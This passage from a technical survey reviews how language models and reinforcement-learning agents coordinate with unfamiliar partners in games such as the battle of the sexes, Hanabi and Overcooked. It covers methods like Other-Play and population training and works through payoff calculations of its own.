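Akata and colleagues checked whether their wording had caused the result. They changed the order and names of the options, described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, and presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 still matched the alternating program in only half the rounds. When they gradually shifted the payoffs until GPT-4 preferred the other option, it chose that option every round and still did not alternate.

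GPT-4 could recognise the pattern, though. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move while it was playing, it predicted the alternation from round 5. When they showed it the same moves as a game between two other players, it did so from round 3. They then had the model predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompting, GPT-4 alternated from round 5, as in the table's second row, and recovered 21 of the 35 points it had lost by insisting.

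This looks like the flexibility that Stastny and colleagues built into their norm-adaptive agents. But the test was easier, because the program kept to its pattern whatever GPT-4 did, like the alternating bots in Melting Pot.

Akata and colleagues also report scores for whole families of games. GPT-4 scored 0.80 in the family that includes this game, 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome. The score is a model's points divided by what it would have earned if both players had always played to its advantage. By that measure, two players who took turns perfectly in the football and ballet game would each score only 0.85, so a low score can reflect either fair play or failed coordination.

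### People who played against GPT-4

In the published version, 195 people played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues told them that each partner could be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. Some played the ordinary model, and the others played one that predicted their move before choosing its own.

In the battle of the sexes, participants matched their partner more often and earned more with the version that predicted first. The estimated gain was 0.74, apparently in points per round, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.15. Two players who take turns perfectly each average 8.5 points per round, so the gain was modest. In the prisoner's dilemma, scores did not clearly differ between the two versions. Participants were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was human.

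Nobody in the experiment played another person, so the results don't show how much worse GPT-4 was than a human partner. A higher rate of matching also doesn't prove that the pairs took turns, since a participant could match every time by always giving way to a stubborn partner and getting 7 points per round.

The participants did not know whether their partner was human, which may have made them more accommodating. In a large preregistered online experiment with several two-player games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people coordinated and cooperated less when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. A model that can take turns might therefore still do worse with people who know it is a model, although the abstract reports the result for coordination games in general, not for this game alone.

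### Newer models and mixed pairs

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses GPT-4's failure to alternate as its reference result for Bach or Stravinsky. More recent experiments have paired different models, which is closer to playing with a stranger.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models from 2024 play 50 rounds of the game. Player A preferred the opera and player B preferred football. Each player's prompt showed the payoffs from that player's perspective. In one condition the models only named an option. In the other two they reasoned first, either step by step or in a private scratchpad. The table shows how far each model was from an equilibrium when it played a copy of itself, averaged over at least ten runs.

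| Model | Names an option only | Reasons step by step | Uses a private scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Without reasoning, three of the four models coordinated almost perfectly with their copies by choosing the opera in nearly every round, although player B preferred football. When they reasoned first, player B started choosing football and coordination got worse. Qwen2.5-32B was the exception, because it had often failed to coordinate without reasoning.

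The measure is a poor guide to turn-taking. It compares how often each player chose each option with the frequencies in the nearest equilibrium of a single round, and it ignores whether the players chose the same option in the same round. With payoffs of 3 and 2, two players who take turns perfectly choose each option half the time and get a distance of 0.2. Two players who switch every round but never match also get 0.2, while a pair in which one player always gives way gets 0. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that the measure only summarises frequencies. A small rise in the table might therefore reflect some turn-taking, though they describe the change under reasoning as a loss of coordination.

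They also had each model play each of the others in both roles, making twelve pairings. The pairs settled on player A's favourite whichever model was player A. Models that had never played each other thus coordinated, apparently by relying on something in both prompts. This may have been the role of player A or the order of the options. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that the models may have been choosing the option listed first, which is a concern because Akata and colleagues had left several smaller models out of their main experiments for choosing the first option more than 95% of the time, whatever it was.

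Either cue works only if it is the same in both prompts. If two companies deploy agents separately, each might describe its agent as player A or list its own favourite first. The agents would then follow the same rule and still choose different options. A test could swap the order of the options in only one player's prompt.

The largest study covers much newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, both against each other and against fixed strategies. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, depending mostly on the model's developer. Coordination rates varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85.

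Those rates pool games with and without conflicting preferences. Suppose half of the games have a common reward and a model always matches in those, but matches 48% of the time in the rest, as in the mixed equilibrium with payoffs of 3 and 2. Its overall rate would be 0.74, in the middle of Affonso's range. Two models with the same rate can also follow different conventions, so similar scores don't show that they would coordinate with each other.

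Letting models send messages, as people did in the 1989 experiment, has not produced a clear pattern. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compares play with and without messages and finds that battle-of-the-sexes results vary greatly with the model and the prompt language, much more than in the prisoner's dilemma. The study used fewer runs for this game because of the computation required, so chance may account for some of the variation. It also adds the two agents' rewards, which shows how often they matched but not whether one of them always gave way.

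### Whether a shared model is a shared convention

Many agents that meet as strangers will run on the same language model. Two copies share the same training, unlike two agents trained from different seeds of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so they might make the same choice without having met.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this with 16 models and with people. They asked open questions, such as the name of a city or a letter of the alphabet. Depending on the condition, subjects earned a reward for any valid answer, for giving the same answer as another subject of their kind, or for giving a different one. When the reward was for matching, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, and two people agreed 31% of the time. When the reward was for differing, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5%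 for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

A shared model therefore acts as a shared convention when all matches are worth the same to both players. In the battle of the sexes, whether it does so depends on how the model chooses. Two players match there if they choose the option with the same name, which means that one insists on their own favourite and the other gives way. Two copies of a model will tend to match if they choose by name but miss if they choose by role, because both will tend to insist or both will tend to give way. GPT-4 always picks its own favourite, so two copies of it would get nothing.

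This distinction may also explain the results of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos. Without reasoning, the models may have picked an option by its name or its place in the list, so copies of the same model chose the same one. When they reasoned about the payoffs, player B began to choose the option it preferred. If this is right, more careful reasoning about one's own interests could make copies of a model worse at coordinating, unless it also leads them to the same method of deciding who yields.

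Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models they were facing an identical copy changed how they reasoned about the other player but had little average effect on the results. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, made copies agree less often in every condition. More randomness would help two copies that both insist on their preferred option in the battle of the sexes, since an occasional concession lets them match, but it would disrupt two copies that already choose the same option by name.

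Companies may also run different versions of a model. Affonso found that cooperation in OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. He measured cooperation, not which of two conventions a model follows, but changes this large make it risky to assume that an updated model will coordinate as its predecessor did. Even if two companies use identical models that always match, one company could get the less favourable outcome every time. It would then have the same reason to deploy a rigid agent as the principals described by Stastny and colleagues.

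## Other-Play: avoiding arbitrary choices

Agents trained separately lack the shared habits that help two copies of one language model match each other's choices. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues propose Other-Play, a training method that makes arbitrary details useless for coordination. They developed and tested it in common-reward games, so its value when preferences conflict is a separate question.

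### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play relies on a game's symmetries, which are relabellings of the states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. For example, in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours, swapping red and blue throughout the deck gives the same game. Two agents that train together may learn that a hint about blue means "play your first card". Nothing in the rules favours blue, so another training run may well use a different colour.

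Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with every symmetry equally likely, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In practice, the training program draws a new relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode, and the two agents act in differently labelled versions of the same game. One agent's blue may then be the other's red, so the convention about blue hints stops earning points.

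Hu and colleagues prove that this objective equals the return the players would get if each independently played a random relabelling of its own policy. Developers can add the method to any self-play algorithm, but they have to supply the symmetries themselves.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two strangers who each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both get 1 point, and otherwise they get nothing. They can't tell the levers apart, so they can only choose at random, and each scores 0.1 points on average.

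Now suppose that one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play agents avoid it, because a pair that trains together can always agree on a lever that pays 1. An Other-Play agent cannot rely on any particular one of those nine, since the relabelling shuffles them. If each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability r and one of the other levers otherwise, their expected return is

0.9r² + (1 − r)²/9.

The expected return is 0.11 if agents never pull the lever that pays less (r = 0) and 0.9 if they always pull it (r = 1), so the best policy is always to pull it. In an experiment with 30 seeds, Other-Play agents did so and earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

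The result depends on both developers using Other-Play. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to choose at random among the nine levers that give a reward of 1. Hu and colleagues argue that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. Their argument assumes that the developers want the same outcome and disagree only about labels.

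### Hanabi with other agents and with people

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited number of hints about colours and ranks. The best possible score is 25. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, then the leading reinforcement-learning method for the game, and treated the permutations of the five colours as the symmetries. They also tested a variant in which agents also learn to predict whether each of their cards is playable. They trained twelve agents for each method, using four network designs with three seeds each.

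| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents have almost identical self-play scores but perform very differently with strangers. Other-Play helped a great deal, but the prediction task alone helped slightly more. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about the cards. Unlike Other-Play, it is specific to Hanabi.

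Some arbitrary conventions survived the relabelling. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention does not depend on which colour is hinted, so shuffling the colours does not change it.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. When games with the same deck were compared, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 pairs, worse in 3 and equally well in 2. The sample is small, and the agents also differed in other ways, since the self-play agent came from an earlier release.

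The scores in the table come from one team's code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tests whether Other-Play also works between different implementations, using Yokai, another cooperative benchmark. Of 22 implementations, 11 reached an adequate self-play score. Agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one environment, and one team wrote all the implementations.

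### Ties between equally good solutions

Other-Play can also have several best solutions that don't work together. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game. In each round, two players each pull one of two levers, gaining 1 point if they match and losing 1 if they don't. Each player sees the other's first choice before the second round.

In the first round, the players can only choose at random. If they fail to match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can both repeat their first choice or both switch to the other lever. Either rule gives an expected total of 0.5 and is optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always miss after a first-round match, and the expected total falls to −0.5.

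When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game, different runs learned different rules. They suggest that the same problem, rather than imperfect training, may explain the gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play scores for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

Treutlein and colleagues repair Other-Play by adding a tie-breaker. Each developer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a randomly initialised neural network that all developers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. This brought cross-play close to the best possible result in their two test games. But if developers can agree on a random network, they can also agree on an arbitrary convention, which Other-Play was supposed to make unnecessary. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose that developers be allowed to share only the general idea of an algorithm, not its code, parameters or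 random seeds. They concede that the boundary between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### One round of the battle of the sexes

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Treutlein and colleagues work out what Other-Play would do in Bach or Stravinsky, so the calculations below extend their idea and are not their own results.

Swapping the names of the two concerts is not a symmetry of this game, because it changes who gets 3 and who gets 2. Hu and colleagues use only relabellings that leave each player in its own role, so they find no symmetry here, and Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play. Treutlein and colleagues also allow relabellings that exchange the players. Swapping the players and the concerts together leaves the payoffs unchanged. A policy that respects this symmetry can distinguish the concerts only as "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", so both players choose their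 own favourite with the same probability, x.

The players match if one insists and the other gives way. Each player insists while the other gives way with probability x(1 − x), and gives way while the other insists with the same probability. The expected payoff is therefore

3x(1 − x) + 2x(1 − x) = 5x(1 − x).

The expected score is 0 if both agents always insist or both always give way, and it is highest, at 1.25, when x = 1/2. Agents from random seeds also average 1.25 in cross-play, because half of the pairs always match and half never do, whereas symmetric agents all match half the time. Other-Play would close the gap between self-play and cross-play by lowering the self-play score from 2.5 to 1.25, without improving scores with strangers.

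Self-interest lowers the expected payoff further. A player whose partner chooses each option half the time does better by always choosing their own favorite, so a developer would gain by abandoning the symmetric policy. The only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1.2. Symmetric equilibria can also be hard to find in larger games. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when players have different rewards, finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point.

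A second way to make training runs agree has the same limit. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies common-reward games in which agents earn a bonus for acting randomly. It proves that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of gradient learning always ends at the same policy, which respects every symmetry of the game. In Hanabi, this approach set a new record for cross-play between seeds. Its agents lose some reward by acting randomly, but they can often recover it after training by always taking their most likely action.

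In Bach or Stravinsky, a bonus with a weight above 1.25 would also lead every run to a single policy. Each player would choose its own favourite slightly more than half the time, up to about 55%, and earn about 1.24. But if the players then always took their most likely action, each would choose its own favourite and both would earn nothing.

Other-Play could do better in a single round if the game had a compromise option. For instance, a third concert that paid both players 2 would serve the same purpose as the 0.9 lever, because meeting there is the only match that stays the same when the players and their favourites swap. Lewis's example with a middle meeting place has such an option.

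The asymmetric version that Stastny and colleagues studied, with payoffs of 4, 1 and 2, 2, has no symmetry even if the players swap, so Other-Play would not change its conventions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the same limit in common-reward games and proposes that agents coordinate on what they are both attending to. When preferences conflict, joint attention would help only if it also determined whose favourite to choose, as a shared coin flip does.

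### Randomising until the first match

Repeated play gives the players a shared history, which can replace a shared label. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analyse repeated coordination games in which players with identical preferences use precedents as focal points. With two options, each player chooses at random until they match, losing one round on average. From then on, they either both repeat the matching choice or both alternate between the two options.

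The same procedure works in Bach or Stravinsky if both players choose each option half the time until they match. If they then repeat the matching choice, one player gets 3 in every round and the other gets 2. Each player is equally likely to be the one who gets 3, so both expect 2.5 per round, which is also what they would average by alternating.

If one player repeats and the other alternates, they miss every other round after their first match, starting with the next one. The table shows each player's expected total over ten rounds.

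| | Partner repeats | Partner alternates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player repeats** | 22.5 | 11.7 |
| **Player alternates** | 11.7 | 22.5 |

The players now have to coordinate on a rule instead of a concert. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, raise this objection to Haller and Crawford, whose approach, they write, "only seems to take the coordination problem one stage backwards". They add that past play cannot determine which rule to follow, because any finite history fits many rules that prescribe different choices in the next round. After a match in round three, for example, a partner could be following a rule that repeats the choice or one that alternates.

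In the two-option game, players who match in the first round can settle on a single option for the second round equally well by repeating their choice or by switching. With three options that pay the same, players who match should repeat, because they can't tell the other two options apart. If they miss, they can both choose the option that neither of them tried, and they match in the second round for certain. Goyal and Janssen accept that there is only one best rule in the three-option case.

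The players could also choose the rule by chance. After the first match, each keeps choosing at random until they match again. If the second match is at the same concert as the first, they repeat from then on; otherwise they alternate. They lose one more round on average, which matters little in a long game, but the method works only if both developers build in this procedure.

### How conflict can break the tie

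The two rules give the same payoff only if the players choose evenly until they first match. Self-interested players would not choose evenly if they expected the match to repeat. Against a partner who chooses evenly and then repeats, a player who always insists on their preferred option gets 3 in every round after the first match, or about 27 points over ten rounds instead of 22.5. Against a partner who alternates after the first match, insisting yields only about 14 points, because the players match in half of the later rounds.

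Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, proves that because of this difference, alternating gives the better symmetric equilibrium in a two-round battle of the sexes. If both players expect to repeat the first match, each has more to gain from matching on its own favourite, so both insist more often and take longer to match. If they expect to alternate, it matters much less whose favourite comes first.

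Extending his method to ten rounds with payoffs of 3 and 2 gives repeaters an expected total of 19.6 points and alternators 22.5. In the first round, repeaters would insist on their own favourite 84% of the time, while alternators would choose each option half the time. Repeaters can't expect more than 2 points per round however long the game lasts, because in equilibrium a player must be as willing to give way as to insist, and giving way never brings more than 2. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, prove more generally that when one player does better than the other after the first match, some of the possible gain is lost even if the players are extremely patient.

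A conflict of interest can therefore settle a choice that common-reward players must make arbitrarily. But it does not always leave a single best rule, since alternating is only one of many fair sequences. Bhaskar finds that a unique best rule usually exists in a finite game if players value later rounds slightly less than earlier ones. In an endless game between patient players, infinitely many rules are best.

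Kuzmics and colleagues propose choosing the simplest of the fair rules. One fair rule always gives the next turn to the player who is behind in total payoff, which for patient players produces the irregular Thue–Morse sequence. Alternating is much simpler, and participants in their experiments almost always reached nearly equal payoffs by taking turns.

For developers, though, agreeing to prefer simple rules would not be enough. Treutlein and colleagues mention that a bias towards simplicity could justify repeating in their two-round lever game. Repeating is also the simpler rule in Bach or Stravinsky, so developers who prefer simple rules would choose alternating only if they first ruled out unequal payoffs.

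Training might also fail to find the better rule. Once a pair has learned to repeat its first match, neither agent gains by switching to alternation on its own. Separate runs could therefore end up with different rules, even though one rule gives both players a higher payoff.

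## Training with a varied population of partners

Population training exposes an agent to many arbitrary conventions so that it has to learn to work with partners who follow different ones, whereas Other-Play tries to keep such conventions out of training. The experiments below all use common-reward games. The calculations for Bach or Stravinsky apply the same methods to conflicting preferences and are not published results.

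### The two-stage recipe

The developer first trains a population of partners and freezes them, so that they learn nothing more. In the second stage, a new agent plays each episode with a partner drawn at random from the population and learns to earn as much as possible on average. With K partners, it maximises

(1/K) × [J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K)],

where J(π, π₁) is the agent's expected return with the first partner, and so on. The result is a best response to the whole mixture. Nobody tells the agent which partner it has drawn, so it needs a memory, usually a recurrent neural network, to work this out from the partner's moves.

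Suppose a Bach fan trains this way on 20-round episodes, with payoffs of 3 and 2. Half of its partners always choose Bach and half always choose Stravinsky.

| Bach fan's policy | Total with a Bach partner | Total with a Stravinsky partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Always Stravinsky | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Open with Stravinsky, then copy the partner's last move | 57 | 40 | 48.5 |
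| Open with Bach, then copy the partner's last move | 60 | 38 | 49 |
| Match in every round | 60 | 40 | 50 |

The agent cannot reach the maximum of 50 because it must make its first choice before it has seen anything. Opening with Bach and then copying is a best response.

The incentive to copy depends on the mixture of partners. If a share b of them plays Bach, copying earns 38(1 − b) points more than always choosing Bach. The gain is 19 points when b is 0.5 and 3.8 when b is 0.9. If every partner plays Bach, the gain is zero and the agent has no incentive to copy. An agent that always chooses Bach then gets a perfect training score but fails when it joins a group of Stravinsky players, as in Melting Pot.

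Whether a population contains both conventions depends on how the developer makes it. If each self-play run is equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky, the chance that 32 runs all agree is about one in two billion. If 95% of runs settle on Bach, the chance that all 32 agree rises to 19%, and a population of eight would contain only Bach players about two-thirds of the time. A developer who knows which convention each partner follows could rebalance a skewed population, but rebalancing cannot add a missing convention.

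### Partners of different skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call their version of this method Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They train 32 partners by self-play, each with its own seed, and save three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, the partner at the point where it earns half of its final reward, and the finished agent. They train the partners separately because agents that train together in a common-reward game tend to end up playing alike.

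They tested the method in a simulation based on the video game Overcooked, which most later work also uses. Two cooks share a kitchen, put ingredients in pots, wait for the soup and serve it, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. The table shows average deliveries per episode across five kitchen layouts. The columns are labeled by how the training partners differed from one another.

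| Test partner | Seed and skill | Seed only | Seed and network design | Seed, skill and network design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to imitate people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

The partners in the "seed only" column are closest to the Bach or Stravinsky example, because they are all competent and differ only in the habits they happened to form. Adding the half-trained and untrained checkpoints more than doubled the score with the partner that imitates human play. Much of the benefit of Fictitious Co-Play therefore comes from training with less skilled partners.

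The part of the benefit that comes from varying partners' skill would carry over poorly to a game with a single choice per round, where a less skilled partner is just an erratic one. Against a partner that chooses at random, always choosing Bach averages 30 points over 20 rounds, while copying the partner averages about 25. Training with many such partners would teach a player who prefers Bach to wait for more evidence before giving way. Partners of varying skill should help more in Melting Pot's version, where players also have to collect objects and find each other.

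Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute episodes with a range of agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any other agent, and people preferred it as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, with the agent choosing its preferred pot only about 55% of the time. The other agents strongly favoured one pot.

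Because the partners are frozen, the agent has to adapt to them, and Strouse and colleagues describe it as prepared to follow a person's lead. The follower loses nothing when both cooks get the same reward from either pot, but in Bach or Stravinsky it gives up its favourite outcome. Over 20 rounds with the copying agent from the first table, a partner who insists on Stravinsky gets 57 points, compared with 50 from perfect turn-taking. Stastny and colleagues describe this exploitation of flexible agents.

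### Rewarding partners for being different

Independent seeds leave variety to chance. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward it directly. They would like each partner to be unpredictable and each pair of partners to act differently, but measuring every pair is slow and the measure has no upper limit. They use a simpler quantity, which they prove is never larger than the original: the entropy of the population's average policy. If π̄(a | s) is the average probability that the partners choose action a in situation s, each partner receives

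reward − α log π̄(a | s).

The logarithm is a large negative number for actions that the population seldom takes, so unusual actions get a bonus. The weight α sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward.

In Bach or Stravinsky, this bonus alone cannot distinguish a useful population from a useless one. The average policy is an even split whether half of the partners always choose Bach and half always choose Stravinsky, or every partner tosses a coin each round. Only the ordinary reward separates the two populations, since a partner that always makes the same choice averages 2.5 with a copy of itself, while a partner that tosses a coin averages 1.25.

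The entropy figures in Overcooked raise the same doubt. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the population's entropy was 0.99 without the bonus and 1.79 at the two highest bonus weights. With six possible actions, 1.79 is the maximum, which agents choosing actions at random would also reach. Zhao and colleagues describe the partners trained with the bonus as less synchronised and harder to predict, but that description would also fit agents acting at random.

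Zhao and colleagues also change the second stage. An agent that maximises its average return can do well with easy partners and neglect the rest, so they train it more often with the partners with whom it earns the least. At the extreme, the agent maximises its return with its worst partner. They show that this also limits how badly the agent can do with a person, provided that some partner in the population plays much like that person.

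When preferences conflict, an agent can earn a low return even with a partner who is easy to work with. A Bach fan that copies its partner perfectly earns 60 with a Bach partner and 38 with a Stravinsky partner, so the rule would keep sending it Stravinsky partners. If the rule drew them twice as often as Bach partners, Bach partners would make up a third of the training games. That is below the 40% at which opening with Bach becomes worthwhile, so the Bach fan would learn to open with Stravinsky. A developer could avoid this by comparing the agent's return with each partner to the best return possible with that partner.

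### Partners made incompatible on purpose

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to giving agents a bonus for acting differently, because two cooks may take different routes around a kitchen and still divide the work in the same way, so that either could replace the other. They count two conventions as different only if the agents score badly together. Their algorithm, CoMeDi, trains each new convention to do well in self-play and badly in cross-play with the earlier ones. LIPO (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) uses a similar idea.

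Their Blind Bandits game shows why independent seeds may not be enough. Each of two players moves left or right several times without seeing the other's moves. The pair receives a reward S if the first player's first move and the second player's last move are both left, a reward G if those two moves are both right and every other move is left, and nothing otherwise. The two conventions are incompatible because they require opposite choices for those two moves.

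With three moves each, players who move at random earn S a quarter of the time and G once in 64 attempts. An untrained first player who starts by going left gets S half the time, and one who starts by going right gets G once in 32. Early learning therefore favours going left unless G is more than 16 times as large as S. Ordinary training typically ended at S. A method that rewards agents for choosing different actions also almost always led both of its agents to S, because 16 different sequences of moves earn S and the agents could differ in moves that don't affect the reward.

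CoMeDi trains its first convention by ordinary self-play, which leads to S. It trains the second to maximize its self-play score minus its cross-play score with the first. Under this objective, any other way of earning S is worth nothing, while G keeps its full value. The second convention consistently ended at G.

The two conventions in the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game have equally large basins of attraction, so training runs with different seeds should reach both. In larger environments, the basins may be more unequal in size.

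Cross-play minimisation should work in Bach or Stravinsky if the developer scores pairs by their joint return, which is 5 for a match on either option. If the first convention is always Bach, a second pair that also chose Bach would gain nothing once its cross-play score is subtracted, so it would move to Stravinsky. CoMeDi penalises each new convention for its score with the most compatible earlier one. Over 20 rounds, a third pair that meets at Bach k times and at Stravinsky the other 20 − k times, in a fixed order, scores 5k with the Bach players and 5(20 − k) with the Stravinsky players. The larger of these two scores is smallest when k is 10, so the third convention would be a fair sequence such as turn-taking, even though the training objective has no fairness term.

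A population needs such partners if its agent is to cope with turn-taking, because copying fails with a partner who alternates every round.

Training agents to score badly together has a side effect that Sarkar and colleagues call handshakes. An agent can make a harmless odd move at the start, such as putting a plate in a strange place, and check whether its partner gives the expected response. If not, the agent treats the game as cross-play and sabotages it. Its low cross-play score then gives no information about its strategy.

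Sarkar and colleagues prevent this with mixed-play. For a random part of an episode, moves come from a mix of self-play and cross-play. For the rest, the agents play with their own partners and try to score well. Agents therefore can no longer conclude from an unusual game state that their partner is a stranger. In a small game where two players move along a line and try to land on the same spot, agents trained without mixed-play stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, which ends the game with a heavy penalty. A moderate amount of mixed-play stopped this and produced a perfect self-play score. With too much mixed-play, the second convention repeated the first in 24% of games.

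The final agent in CoMeDi is not a best response to the population. Sarkar and colleagues train it by self-play while also teaching it to imitate the moves of eight conventions, and they suggest that future agents could make better use of the history of play. They tested it in Overcooked with 25 people. In a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks easily block each other, the average scores were:

| Partner for the person | Average score |
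|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| Cross-play minimisation without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Bonus for acting differently | 2.24 |
| Ordinary self-play | 2.08 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |

People followed several conventions, and no player kept to a single one throughout. Of the moments of play that Sarkar and colleagues could match to one convention, half fitted the one found by ordinary self-play, a quarter fitted the third and 15% fitted the eighth. Three of the eight conventions never appeared.

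CoMeDi can also miss conventions that people use. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a version of Overcooked in which cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, and mixing the two plans can leave the kitchen in a state the players cannot recover from. CoMeDi's population contained no tomato strategies, and agents trained on it did poorly with people. Mixed-play is the likely cause, since it requires good play from any mixture of two conventions. It might also rule out a convention in Allelopathic Harvest, where players take a long time to undo a half-planted field, but it should not in repeated Bach or Stravinsky, where a mismatch affects only one round.

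### More variety and worse coordination

These methods measure variety differently, but all are based on the assumption that more of it helps. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested this in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. They built a population by searching systematically for Overcooked teams that differed in how often the cooks picked up onions, picked up dishes and filled pots. They trained one agent with memory on this population and one on each of four existing populations. TrajeDi rewards partners for producing different sequences of play, and HSP gives each partner a different random reward for each subtask.

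| Training population | Variety of behaviour | Variety of skill | Loss when the partner changes | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic search | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |

The population with the most varied behaviour, which came from a systematic search, produced the worst partner for strangers. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between variety of behaviour and score with strangers was −0.4, but without the searched population it was 0.2. The study therefore shows that variety is not enough to produce a good partner for strangers, but does not show that it is harmful. The searched population was also unusual because its agents varied far less in skill than those in the others,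 and all started from one trained network in which the search changed only the last layer.

Hedayatian and colleagues think the important thing is whether the population teaches the agent to recognise its partner. To measure this, they replace the partner halfway through an episode and record how much the return falls. An agent that has learned what its first partner is like should do worse after the change. The agent trained on the searched population did slightly better, which suggests that it played the same way with everyone. The correlation between this measure and the score with strangers was 0.7, but with only five populations, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The strangers also came from a procedure much like the one behind HSP, which gave the HSP agent an advantage.

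The measure has another problem in the 20-round example. If the partner switches to the other convention halfway, an agent that copies its partner's last move loses only 2.5 points on average, while an agent that commits after seeing the first move loses 25. Both average 49 when the partner doesn't switch. The second agent would score much higher on the test of partner modelling, although only the first could follow a partner that switches.

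### Larger populations and partners written by language models

If a population has to contain every convention that a stranger might follow, the obvious solution is to make it larger. Memory limits its size, because most methods train a separate network for each partner. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScaPT, a method in which partners share most of one network and each has only a small part of its own. With 128 gigabytes of memory, ScaPT could train eight partners in five-player Hanabi, while two earlier methods could train only one.

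They also ran the earlier methods on the shared network and varied the population size. The table shows scores in five-player Hanabi with agents trained by other methods, which use self-play.

| Partners in the population | TrajeDi | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

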